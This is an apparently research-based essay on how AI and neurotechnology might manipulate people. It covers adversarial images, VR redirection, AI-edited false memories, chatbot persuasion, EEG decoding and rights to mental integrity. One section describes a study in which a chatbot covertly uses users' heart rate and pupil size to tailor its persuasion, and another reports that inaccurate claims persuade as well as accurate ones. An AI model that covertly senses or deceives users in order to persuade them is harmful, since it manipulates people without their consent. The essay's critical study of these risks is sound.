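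Results in people come from functional MRI, which measures whole brain regions instead of small groups of neurons. Shinkle and Lescroart showed two people pictures designed for five visual regions. In both people, four of the five regions each responded most to the pictures designed for that region, though not all of the differences were statistically significant. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) found in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* that pictures based on a model of one person's brain produced stronger responses in that person than pictures based on a group model.

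The amygdala experiment in *NeuroVolve* comes closest to targeting emotion, but its detailed results are less impressive than the headline result. In the six volunteers, pictures meant to raise amygdala activity did so more than neutral photographs, but no more than existing photographs that a model had selected from 72,000. The effect of pictures meant to lower activity did not differ significantly from that of neutral ones. The pictures that raised activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as open-mouthed smiles, which advertisers already use. The phobia trial of neurofeedback also showed that amygdala activity can change while people feel just as afraid as before.

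### Small changes that alter what people report seeing

Computer scientists have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to a photograph, called adversarial perturbations, can make a vision model confidently mistake a bear for a truck. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that people, who had seemed immune, are also slightly susceptible.

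In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw an altered photograph, followed by a pattern that cut short their processing of it. They then chose between the true category and the one the alteration favoured. They made more errors than with a control photograph, to which the researchers had added the same alteration upside down. However, the changes were fairly large and might have caused errors simply by obscuring useful detail.

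Later experiments avoided this problem by using much smaller changes and giving people unlimited time. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck". The researchers asked which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. People chose the predicted version more often than chance even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. With changes of 2 to 16 levels, they chose it on average 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

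People who saw a single altered picture still usually named its contents correctly. The alteration influenced their choice when the visible content gave no reason to prefer one option over another. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that such changes might make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but they tested only categories of objects and animals.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a far larger effect. They computed the changes with a "robustified" network, which had been trained on pictures altered to fool it and so had learned to ignore changes that people also ignore. They showed 119 people recruited online each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. At the main limit on how much a picture could be changed, about 90% of answers no longer named the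 original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular replacement category, 60% of answers named it. People failed to name the original animal about as often at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect did not depend on a very brief glimpse.

The two teams measured the size of a change differently. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used the overall distance between two pictures. They allowed changes of up to 30 units, while two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly, a 30-unit change would shift every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255.

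| Experiment | Size of change | Viewing time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, single pictures | Up to 32 levels | Brief, then masked | Errors 4 to 9 percentage points above the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, cat-or-truck pairs | Up to 2 levels | Unlimited | 52% chose as predicted; chance was 50% |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | About 20 levels if spread evenly | 200 milliseconds | 60% named the chosen animal; chance was 11% |

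The effect depends heavily on how closely the model's vision resembles human vision, not only on the size of the changes. Under the same size limit of 30, changes computed by an ordinary network barely affected people. As models improve, smaller changes may have larger effects.

A change that is small in this mathematical sense may still be easy to see. The robustified network adds features that people recognise, so someone who reports seeing a frog in an altered picture of a dog is partly describing what the picture now shows. This is more like skilful retouching than a hidden command, but it could still deceive someone who assumed the picture was unaltered.

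*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) questions whether people and networks share these weaknesses. It re-examined earlier experiments and found that agreement between the two was weak and highly variable. People seemed to be making educated guesses from features such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance once the study controlled for the choice of pictures and answers. The cat-and-truck experiment answers part of this criticism, because the same pair of pictures drew different choices depending on the question, but it doesn't rule out guessing from a faint texture. That would hardly matter to a manipulator, as long as the guesses went in the intended direction.

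### Adapting the pictures to the viewer

Two recent experiments tailored images to individual people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated ambiguous handwritten digits that could pass for, say, a 3 or a 7. In the final stage, 18 people each classified about 500 of these digits, and the researchers used the answers to adjust a separate model for each person. They then paired the participants and generated new digits meant to make one person in each pair see, for example, a 3 and the other a 7.

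Personal models helped only a little. The two people gave different answers, both from the intended pair, about 3 percentage points more often than with the original digits. Among those cases, the share in which each person gave the answer meant for them rose by about 12%. The learning used only people's button presses, not brain signals.

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to guide an image generator. Ten people memorised a target picture and then watched a series of others. Software scored how closely their brain responses matched a target response, and these scores guided the generator. Over ten rounds, participants rated the new pictures as increasingly similar to the one they had memorised. This brought the pictures closer to something already in participants' minds and did not change what they wanted or believed. The evidence that the EEG scores tracked participants'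 ratings comes from only six people. The team excluded the other four for poor recordings but did not document a numerical cut-off.

The same team also tried to make people feel better. Average ratings of the pictures rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from sad to happy, but here the software learned from the ratings, not from EEG. The rise may mean only that the software found more pleasant pictures.

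### Altered scenes in virtual and mixed reality

A headset can change much more than a single picture. *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (Tseng et al., 2022) explains that this works because people tend to trust their eyes when vision conflicts with touch or balance, and often fail to notice a small conflict. In redirected walking, the software slowly rotates the virtual scene as the user walks. The user corrects for the rotation without realising it and follows a curved path across the real room while seeming to walk straight. Similar techniques guide a user's hand to a different real object from the one they see, change their posture, or make a virtual object feel heavy.

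Developers invented these techniques for harmless reasons, such as fitting a large virtual building into a small living room. They work best when nobody notices, so researchers have measured how much they can alter before people do. Steinicke and colleagues (2010) found that software could make people physically turn about 49% more or 20% less than the turn they saw, and could lead them along an arc with a radius of 22 metres while they believed they were walking straight. Suma and colleagues (2011) moved doors and corridors behind participants as they explored a virtual building, and only one of the 77 definitely noticed a change.

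These experiments show that a headset can control where someone walks without their knowledge. Tseng and colleagues used workshops to explore possible misuse and built two demonstrations of how the techniques could lead to physical harm. *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* (2023) cites work by Mhaidli and Schaub on advertising techniques unique to immersive devices, including altering what consumers see to bias what they consume. Mhaidli and Schaub constructed scenarios of possible future advertising but did not measure sales.

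Mixed reality headsets add virtual objects to a view of the real surroundings. This creates another risk, because the user has to act in the real world. Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested 21 people in person, using virtual content to interfere with their vision, their hearing or their awareness of their surroundings. The interference made them worse at simple tasks, and some effects continued into later trials without interference. In interviews, participants described strategies they had developed to protect themselves, some of which had backfired. Noticing that something is wrong is therefore not enough for protection, and a user who has learned to distrust the display may also ignore a genuine warning.

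### False memories

A false memory can last much longer than a misperception, which usually ends when the picture changes or the headset comes off. People also have little reason to question a false memory, because it feels like any other memory.

Psychologists could create false memories long before generative AI. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which a quarter of participants falsely reported having been lost in a shopping mall as children, as did 35% in a larger repeat. In another experiment, half the participants came to remember all or part of an invented event after three interviews that used a doctored childhood photograph and imagination exercises. This method needed a patient interviewer and a hand-edited picture for each person. AI can now edit pictures automatically, which makes the method much easier to use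 on a large scale.

Virtual reality can have a similar effect on children. Segovia and Bailenson (2009) told 55 preschool and elementary-school children about events that had never happened to them, such as swimming with whales. Some then watched a virtual version of themselves taking part, some watched another virtual child, some imagined the event and some just waited. The researchers questioned the children before this, immediately afterwards and about five days later. Among the older children, both those who had watched themselves and those who had only imagined the event formed more false memories than those who had waited. Preschool children were about equally likely to form false memories in all four groups.

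In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 200 people looked at 24 photographs, did an unrelated task and then saw a second set of images or videos. Each group saw either the same photographs, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos made from the originals, or AI-generated videos made from the edited versions. Some edits added soldiers to a scene or removed visible effects of climate change. The researchers then asked participants what was in the original photographs.

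People who watched videos of the edited versions reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals twice, and were 1.19 times as confident in their false memories. When the edits involved people in the picture, 45.3% of this group's reported memories were false. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they are less likely to have selected a lucky result.

The experiment tested memory for photographs that participants had seen earlier in the study, most of which had nothing to do with their own lives. People can more easily confuse two similar versions of a stranger's photograph than misremember their own wedding. The results also do not show how many of the errors would last for weeks, or whether someone who wrongly remembered soldiers at a protest would change their opinion of the government. None of these experiments tested whether people formed lasting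 false beliefs about the world. *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* suggests that immersive devices could have longer-term effects by acting on memory, but for adults this is still a projection.

Of the studies of AI-designed pictures and virtual scenes described here, only Segovia and Bailenson's checked for effects days later. The experiments with altered animal pictures and redirected walking recorded responses within seconds, and the mixed-reality study's continuing effects appeared within the same session.

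False memories of this kind can form without anyone intending to manipulate the viewer. Some phone cameras already combine the best parts of several shots or remove unwanted objects. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe how such a feature might erase a bystander who later proves important to a criminal case, and how the photographer might then remember the scene without that person.

### What a headset already measures

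Redirected walking depends on the headset tracking exactly where the user is looking and standing. The headset has to track the head many times a second to draw the scene from the right angle, so a user cannot switch this tracking off and still use the device. Most headsets also track the hands and map the room, and some record gaze, pupil size and facial movements.

People in virtual reality can be identified by their movements alone. Miller and colleagues (2020) recorded 511 people watching virtual-reality videos. Their system identified the right person 95% of the time after training on less than five minutes of data from each. Nair and colleagues (2023) did the same with more than 50,000 players of a rhythm game, reaching 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movement. In another study that year, Nair's team compared the movements of about 1,000 players with their questionnaire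 answers and could infer more than 40 personal attributes, including background, habits and health. Some were mundane, such as height, which the headset's position reveals. A manipulator could use such inferences to recognise a returning customer who had not logged in, or to choose which approach to try first.

Gaze reveals more about the present moment, including what someone looked at, for how long and in what order, often before they have decided anything. A 2020 review by Kröger and colleagues lists research linking eye-tracking data to interests, fears, emotional state, drug use and sexual preferences. Most of this research comes from laboratory studies of groups. A long look is also ambiguous, since the man in the virtual shopping street may stare at a jacket because he likes it or because he finds it ridiculous.

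Headset designers can limit what data apps receive. Apple's Vision Pro uses gaze to control its menus, but apps receive only what the user selects by tapping their fingers together, not where the user is looking. This stops outside apps from using gaze data to track every glance, though the user still has to trust Apple.

A few research headsets also record brain activity. *Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) describes one, Galea, that combines a virtual-reality display with eight EEG sensors. Participants searched a virtual desk as it might look through a visual prosthesis, reduced to a grid of ten by ten spots of light. The software calculated an engagement score from the strength of three brain rhythms:

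engagement = β / (α + θ),

where β (beta) is the fastest of the three and θ (theta) the slowest. It compared each score with the person's own level before training. After each trial, some participants received feedback based on their score and others received a sham that looked the same. A company that claimed its headset could influence people better by reading their brains would need the same kind of comparison.

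## How much would brain signals add to ordinary AI persuasion?

Measuring someone's engagement helps a persuader only if it leads to a better choice of what to say or show next. Chatbots already change people's opinions using only text, so brain signals would add something only if they made persuasion more effective than text alone.

### What chatbots achieve with words alone

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. Talking to the leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points more than having no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than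 a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

The study's result on personalisation is the most relevant here, because a brain signal would be one more way to fit a message to a person. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with facts such as age and party, or used a second model with all this information to pick the most promising reply. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence, rather than just telling it to be persuasive, added 2.29 points.

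The 2025 experiments are the better guide to political conversations because they were very large and tried several methods, but not all studies have found such small benefits from personalisation. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages an AI had tailored to people's personality or values could be more persuasive than generic ones, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting.

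Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Compared with a chat about something else, AI moved opinions by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and untrained people by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed, so its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies, not from insight into the listener. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

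When 2,782 of the participants rated the statements again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI can also change what people do. In another of the 2026 experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. In the same study, effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a system that used brain signals to maximise agreement might not increase sales.

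### What decoders can recover in late 2026

Decoders work best on speech that a person is trying to produce. Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that an implant let a man with ALS communicate using a 125,000-word vocabulary, with a word error rate of about 2.5%. The system needed half an hour of training before he could use a 50-word vocabulary, and more training for the larger one. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that performance can also decline over time and decoders may need substantial recalibration.

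Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, is harder to decode. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from four people with implants in the motor cortex. Three of them imagined saying sentences shown on a screen, and the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. For the two who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate was 26% to 54%. Training used up to an hour of imagined sentences as well as earlier recordings of attempted speech.

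The participants cooperated in those tests, but the researchers could also decode some inner speech they had not asked for. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. When the researchers asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. A persuader with access to such an implant might therefore catch a silently repeated number or phrase, but not a train of thought.

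Scanners can recover some meaning without surgery. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang and colleagues (2023) had three people listen to 16 hours of stories during functional MRI. Their decoder uses a language model to propose sequences of words, predicts the brain response to each, and keeps the sequences whose predicted responses best match the scan. It got 92% to 94% of words wrong by the usual measure, but the software researcher Andy Matuschak points out that this measure is misleading because the decoder is designed to recover the gist, not the exact words.

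Tang and colleagues also tested whether people could resist. While listening to a story, participants silently counted in sevens, named animals or told themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story made decoding significantly worse. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. These results are reassuring about forced mind-reading in a scanner, but less so about covert use, because people have to know a decoder is running before they try to defeat it. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) have since tested ways to transfer a decoder from one person to another, which would reduce the hours of scanning each new person needs.

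Imagined pictures are harder to decode than pictures a person is looking at. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, compared published results for five decoders and found accuracy 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined images. Every reconstruction that researchers could check against a real picture came from functional MRI scans of someone who had memorised the picture beforehand. Impressive examples can also mislead, because an image generator can produce a convincing match even from scrambled brain data if someone runs it many times and picks the best result.

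Consumer headsets use EEG, which gives much less detail. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 723 people who read or listened to five million words. The model could identify individual words, including some absent from its training data. It did worse with EEG than with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which needs laboratory equipment, and worse with listening than with reading. *Brain-CLIPLM* treats EEG as a source of compressed meaning from which a language model can build a plausible sentence, rather than as a record of the sentence itself.

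A chatbot already has the text its user is reading, because it generated that text. Data on how the user reacts to it would be more useful for persuasion.

### Reading a reaction

Decoding agreement during a conversation has not yet worked. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) trained an agreement decoder on two people as they watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target for about nine minutes. It classified the jumps correctly 64% of the time for one person and 67% for the other. The two then listened to a chatbot finish sentences with expected or strange words, such as soup that tasted of mould. The decoder's output fluctuated throughout and showed no clear response to those words. Decoding mental effort worked better, but the decoded effort rose significantly as a spelling game got harder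 in only one of the two people tested.

Satisfaction with a picture is easier to detect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded ten people as they judged AI-generated images, and their best decoder correctly distinguished satisfaction from dissatisfaction 80.7% of the time. The team then had software redraw an image until the decoder detected satisfaction or the attempts ran out. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images people found satisfactory rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92%, though some of this gain may have come from trying again. The team also excluded images that people changed their minds about, which removed the mixed reactions a persuader would most want to detect.

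Both experiments used 64 electrodes in a laboratory. Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2018) used a cheaper wireless headset to record brain signals from 23 people watching film clips. Their software correctly classified whether people rated a clip's emotion as pleasant or unpleasant about 62% of the time, and it was about as accurate at distinguishing calm from excited.

A device can detect someone's reactions without decoding their thoughts. In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, the ethicist Marcello Ienca (2026) draws a related distinction between decoding what someone is thinking now and inferring traits, risks or levels of attention from statistical patterns in brain data. Knowing only that a headset's wearer tires easily in the evening might be more useful to an advertiser than occasionally recovering a word from the wearer's thoughts.

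### Do brain data predict what people will buy?

Brain data can sometimes predict purchases better than questionnaires, though the best evidence comes from scanners. In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson and colleagues (2007) used functional MRI to scan 26 people as they viewed products and then prices. Brain activity just before each decision correctly predicted about 60% of their choices to buy or not. It also improved slightly on predictions based on what they said they liked and would pay.

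Some studies find that a small group's brain activity predicts how the wider public will behave. Berns and Moore (2012), in *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, scanned 27 teenagers as they listened to songs by little-known artists. Over the next three years, songs that had produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens tended to sell better, but the teenagers' ratings did not predict sales. Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures*, tested functional MRI, EEG, eye tracking and measures such as heart rate on 37 television advertisements. Functional MRI most improved questionnaire-based predictions of the advertisements' effect on sales.

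An advertiser could use this kind of research without scanning its customers' brains, by scanning a few dozen paid volunteers and showing everyone the advertisement that did best. The studies support using brain data to choose between finished advertisements, but they do not test whether reading a particular customer's brain makes that customer easier to persuade.

### An invented example with two messages

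Suppose a campaign has two messages for the same policy, one about saving money and one about fairness. Half the audience are savers, whom the money message moves by 4 points and the fairness message by 2. For the other half, the effects are reversed. If a decoder identifies the listener's type correctly with probability p, the average shift is

4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

| How the campaign chooses | Correct choices | Average shift |
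|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 3 points |
| A decoder that is right 70% of the time | 70% | 3.4 points |
| A majority vote over five independent readings from that decoder | 84% | 3.7 points |
| A perfect decoder | 100% | 4 points |

The 70% decoder adds 0.4 points compared with guessing. This is close to the 0.43 points that personalisation added in the real experiments, but only because of the numbers chosen here. A campaign that rewrote both messages so that each moved everyone by one more point would also reach 4 points, without a decoder.

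Guessing is also too weak a comparison. The campaign could ask listeners what they care about, or have a chatbot infer it from their first reply. If that identified the right type 70% of the time, a brain decoder would help only where it corrected the chatbot's mistakes. A decoder helps more when the wrong message backfires. If a mismatched message moved people 2 points the wrong way, guessing would produce an average gain of 1 point, while a decoder that was right 70% of the time would produce 2.2.

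The example mainly leaves out fast feedback. The campaign chooses once between two fixed messages, so it can't do better than 4 points. A system that measured the reaction to every sentence could drop an argument halfway through, and over many listeners it could learn to write messages that worked better than either original.

It also leaves out direct stimulation, which could change the listener instead of the message. The kind of ultrasound that made volunteers repeat winning choices might also make someone more responsive to a reward offered during a sales pitch, but this is speculation.

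### A chatbot that used heart rate and pupil size

No published experiment appears to have tested a chatbot that adapts its arguments to a person's brain signals. The closest experiment used heart rate and pupil size instead. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements after each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the measurements nor the instructions. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

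While the sensing was secret, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all four conversations, opinions on a seven-point scale moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals. People moved at least one point towards its position in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

The 0.57-point effect is equivalent to about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, which looks very large. In the 2025 experiments, the average benefit of personalisation was less than a twentieth of that, and a whole conversation with a leading model had roughly the same effect. The estimate is very imprecise because the study had only 24 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 18 points.

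The experiment also cannot show that the signals caused the difference, because the chatbot received them together with new instructions. With both, it asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which may have been more persuasive regardless of the listener's signals. A preliminary test gives some reason to think the signals mattered. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in almost every reply when the chatbot had both the data and the instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. However, they judged whether replies looked adapted, not whether they persuaded anyone. A better comparison would keep the instructions the same and sometimes give the chatbot another person's signals.

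Ratings of persuasiveness fell after participants learned about the sensing, but the study found no matching fall in how far their opinions moved. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the order of the conversations could explain the drop in ratings. Knowing about the sensing also did not make its influence easy to detect. One participant who knew that the chatbot was using the signals said that "during the chat, I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

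### Is it a small improvement or a different kind of influence?

The sceptical view is that brain access would add little to text, which is cheap and reaches anyone with a phone. According to the best evidence, AI's persuasive power comes from the amount of information it supplies, and detailed knowledge of the listener has added less than a point. A decoder would have to improve on what the chatbot can already infer from the user's replies, and today's headsets cannot reliably detect agreement in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the number of people who see a message can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive it is, and far more people own phones than headsets.

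The opposing view is that continuous feedback from the brain would be a different kind of influence, so one-off personalisation is a poor guide to its effects. A brain signal could change with every sentence, whereas age and party affiliation stay the same throughout a conversation. Because the signal is hard to withhold, a system could also find out which argument had worked on someone who was trying to hide their reaction.

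Such feedback could also train the persuader. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief, then had it choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for models that large companies had already trained extensively. The training data came from people who rated their opinions when asked, whereas a headset might supply a score for every sentence and so create an incentive to influence the user.

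*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for a related failure in devices meant to help their users. The failure occurs when AI assistance improves a short-term measure, such as typing speed, while outcomes that matter more to the user get worse. In persuasion, that short-term measure could be a brief feeling of agreement.

For now, the sceptical view is better supported, at least for single conversations and the headsets people can buy. But the personalisation experiments gave models facts about a person rather than continuous measurements of their reactions, so they do not rule out a larger effect from continuous feedback. Such an effect would require a brain signal that tracks changes of mind and adds information beyond the person's words. The decoders described here detected reactions to a cursor moving the wrong way, a satisfying picture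 or a pleasant film clip, but none has detected someone being persuaded.

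## What would a right to mental integrity protect?

Playing the jingle to a sleeper and retuning the implant both seem wrong, even if neither does much damage to the person affected. Scholars who defend a right to mental integrity try to explain why, and to distinguish such cases from the ordinary ways people change one another's minds. Most agree that the right protects people against some kinds of nonconsensual interference with the mind, but they disagree about which kinds.

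Some proponents of a right to mental integrity have in mind a moral right, which people ought to respect whatever the law says, while others want a legal right that a court could enforce. Whether existing law already contains such a right is a separate question from what the right ought to protect.

### The main proposals

In 2014 the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) explains that this right combines the freedom to determine one's own thoughts with freedom from severe interference by the state or anyone else. Bublitz and Merkel find it strange that cutting someone's hair can be a crime while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. In their examples of interference, a restaurant spikes drinks with a substance that increases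 appetite, an online shop uses images too brief to notice, and someone secretly alters another person's brain activity through an implanted electrode. These examples resemble the invented cases of the headband, the implant and the headset.

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, propose four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Under their narrow definition, quoted by Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023) in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, an action threatens mental integrity only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, the person has not given informed consent, and it causes physical or psychological harm. Coercive or unconsented uses of neurotechnology that do no harm fall under cognitive liberty, which is therefore close to what Douglas and Forsberg call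 mental integrity.

Also in 2017, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues set out four priorities for neurotechnology and AI: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. They count mental integrity as part of a person's identity. According to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*, the NeuroRights Foundation now promotes five rights that grew out of this work: personal identity, free will, mental privacy, protection against bias, and fair access to technologies that enhance the mind. Unlike the other four, fair access entitles people to a technology rather than protecting them from one. Someone whose implant had been retuned to sell him a service would probably appeal to the right to free will or personal identity.

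*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (2018), by the philosopher Andrea Lavazza, defines mental integrity more broadly, as a person's "mastery" of their mental states and brain data. Under this definition, nobody may read, spread or alter these without consent in order to condition the person. Lavazza recalls that Henry David Thoreau, jailed for not paying his poll tax, was amused that the state could lock up his body but not his thoughts. Lavazza fears that people could lose this private refuge. In his view, a violation need not cause harm, because someone who knows that others can read their thoughts is already less free to decide how to live.

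Nita Farahany, who has warned about BCIs steering their users' choices, prefers the term cognitive liberty, which she defines as self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. It includes freedom of thought, mental privacy, and the right to examine and alter one's own mind. It could apply to a chatbot as well as an implant, because it is not limited to neurotechnology. She accepts that society may restrict it when the harm to others is great enough.

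### How integrity differs from privacy and continuity

Mental privacy concerns what others learn about a mind, and mental integrity concerns what they do to it. Ienca and Andorno illustrate privacy with a *Star Trek* novel in which Captain Kirk wants a telepath to search his visitors' minds for a spy. Searching them all would invade many innocent people's privacy without changing what any of them thought.

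Lavazza's definition covers both, which Zohny and colleagues consider a mistake. They discuss an example by Lavazza and a co-author in which religious extremists scan a captive to find out whether his conversion is sincere. The scan wrongs him, but his mental life remains as coherent as before. Separating the two rights also helps with the invented cases. If the headband's maker sold EEG recordings to an insurer, it would violate the wearer's privacy without altering her mind. If it instead played the jingle at fixed times, it could interfere with her mind without measuring anything. The adaptive shopping street does both, since it reads the user's attention to change what he sees.

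Psychological continuity means remaining recognisably the same person over time. Ienca and Andorno treat it as a version of the right to identity, adapted to technologies that can alter mental states central to someone's personality. Suppose an implant secretly makes a shy man outgoing and he is happier for it. The change does no obvious harm, so it would not violate mental integrity as they define it, but it could violate continuity. The jingle is unlikely to threaten continuity, because a new taste in drinks would not change who someone is.

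### Three reasons to recognise the right

Douglas and Forsberg collect three reasons for a legal right to mental integrity, which they understand as protection against certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with the mind. They do not claim that any of the three reasons succeeds.

Douglas and Forsberg begin with intuitions about cases. A barista thinks a regular customer looks low and slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In a second version, he looks wheezy and she slips in an asthma drug, which eases his breathing for the same length of time. Both drugs interfere with his body to about the same degree. Douglas and Forsberg judge that giving him the antidepressant is more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way, and a duty not to interfere with minds would explain the difference. Such a duty would also explain why it is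 wrong to hypnotise someone against their will, which need not interfere with the body at all. The argument's weakness is that it gives readers who find the barista's two acts equally bad no reason to change their minds.

A second reason is consistency with the right to bodily integrity. If people have that right because they own themselves, they should have a similar right over their minds, which are at least as central to who they are. If the bodily right exists to protect autonomy, interference with the mind can threaten autonomy just as much. This is a strong argument for some right to mental integrity, but it does little to define the right's limits. The mind lacks the fairly clear boundary that skin gives the body, because other people help to form it from birth.

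The third reason is that new technology weakens three objections to the right. The first is that the law need not protect minds because nobody can control them from outside. Bublitz and Merkel accept that this may have been reasonable in the 1940s, but argue that neurotechnology has changed the situation. The experiments support their argument better for mood than for opinions, since nobody has yet used a device to implant an opinion.

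The second objection is that the right to bodily integrity already covers the serious cases. Douglas and Forsberg answer with the example of a housemate who notices that you have a sore leg, creeps into your room at night and uses magnetic stimulation to reduce the pain. The magnets never touch you, so the law on bodily interference may not apply, yet she has clearly done something wrong. The headband's jingle and the headset's altered street involve even less physical intrusion.

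The third objection is that mental changes are too hard to prove. English criminal law already counts psychological injury as bodily harm, but only if it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness and an expert confirms it. Douglas and Forsberg suggest that brain imaging might provide evidence of subtler changes. The phobia trial of neurofeedback gives reason to doubt this, because amygdala activity fell while patients reported as much fear as before. A court that relied on the scan alone would have found a change that the patients had not noticed.

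### Which changes would violate it?

The broadest threshold would count any change the person had not consented to. It would cover all three invented cases, but it would also forbid ordinary parts of life, such as advertisements, compulsory history lessons and music in cafés. Zohny and colleagues point out that people alter one another's mental states whenever they talk, and that nobody could grow up in a society without such influence.

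Limiting the right to harmful influences would make it cover both too much and too little. Zohny and colleagues imagine a loved one sincerely telling someone that they are a disappointment. The words may be devastating, but nobody has a right to be protected from hearing them. The limit would also exclude manipulation that leaves people no worse off. The woman with the headband may enjoy the new drink as much as her old one, and the man with the implant may get good value from the wellness service. A violation of the body does not require harm either. Douglas and Forsberg describe an intruder who injects a sleeper with a tiny amount of sterile salt water. The injection has no noticeable effect, but the intruder has still wronged the sleeper.

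Ienca and Andorno's definition requires direct manipulation of neural signals as well as harm, so it doesn't outlaw hurtful remarks. This excludes the headset, which works through the eyes, and probably the headband, which works through the ears. The retuned implant would qualify, but only if it harmed the man. The definition therefore covers at most one of the three cases, though the other rights they propose might cover more.

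A third threshold is whether the influence bypasses reasoning. Zohny and colleagues illustrate this with three ways you could come to believe that the Earth is flat. In the first, someone argues for it and you hear the argument. In the second, a device stimulates your auditory cortex so that you hear the same words without any sound. You can judge the argument in both cases. In the third, a device changes your brain so that you believe the claim without having considered it, which takes away your chance to judge it.

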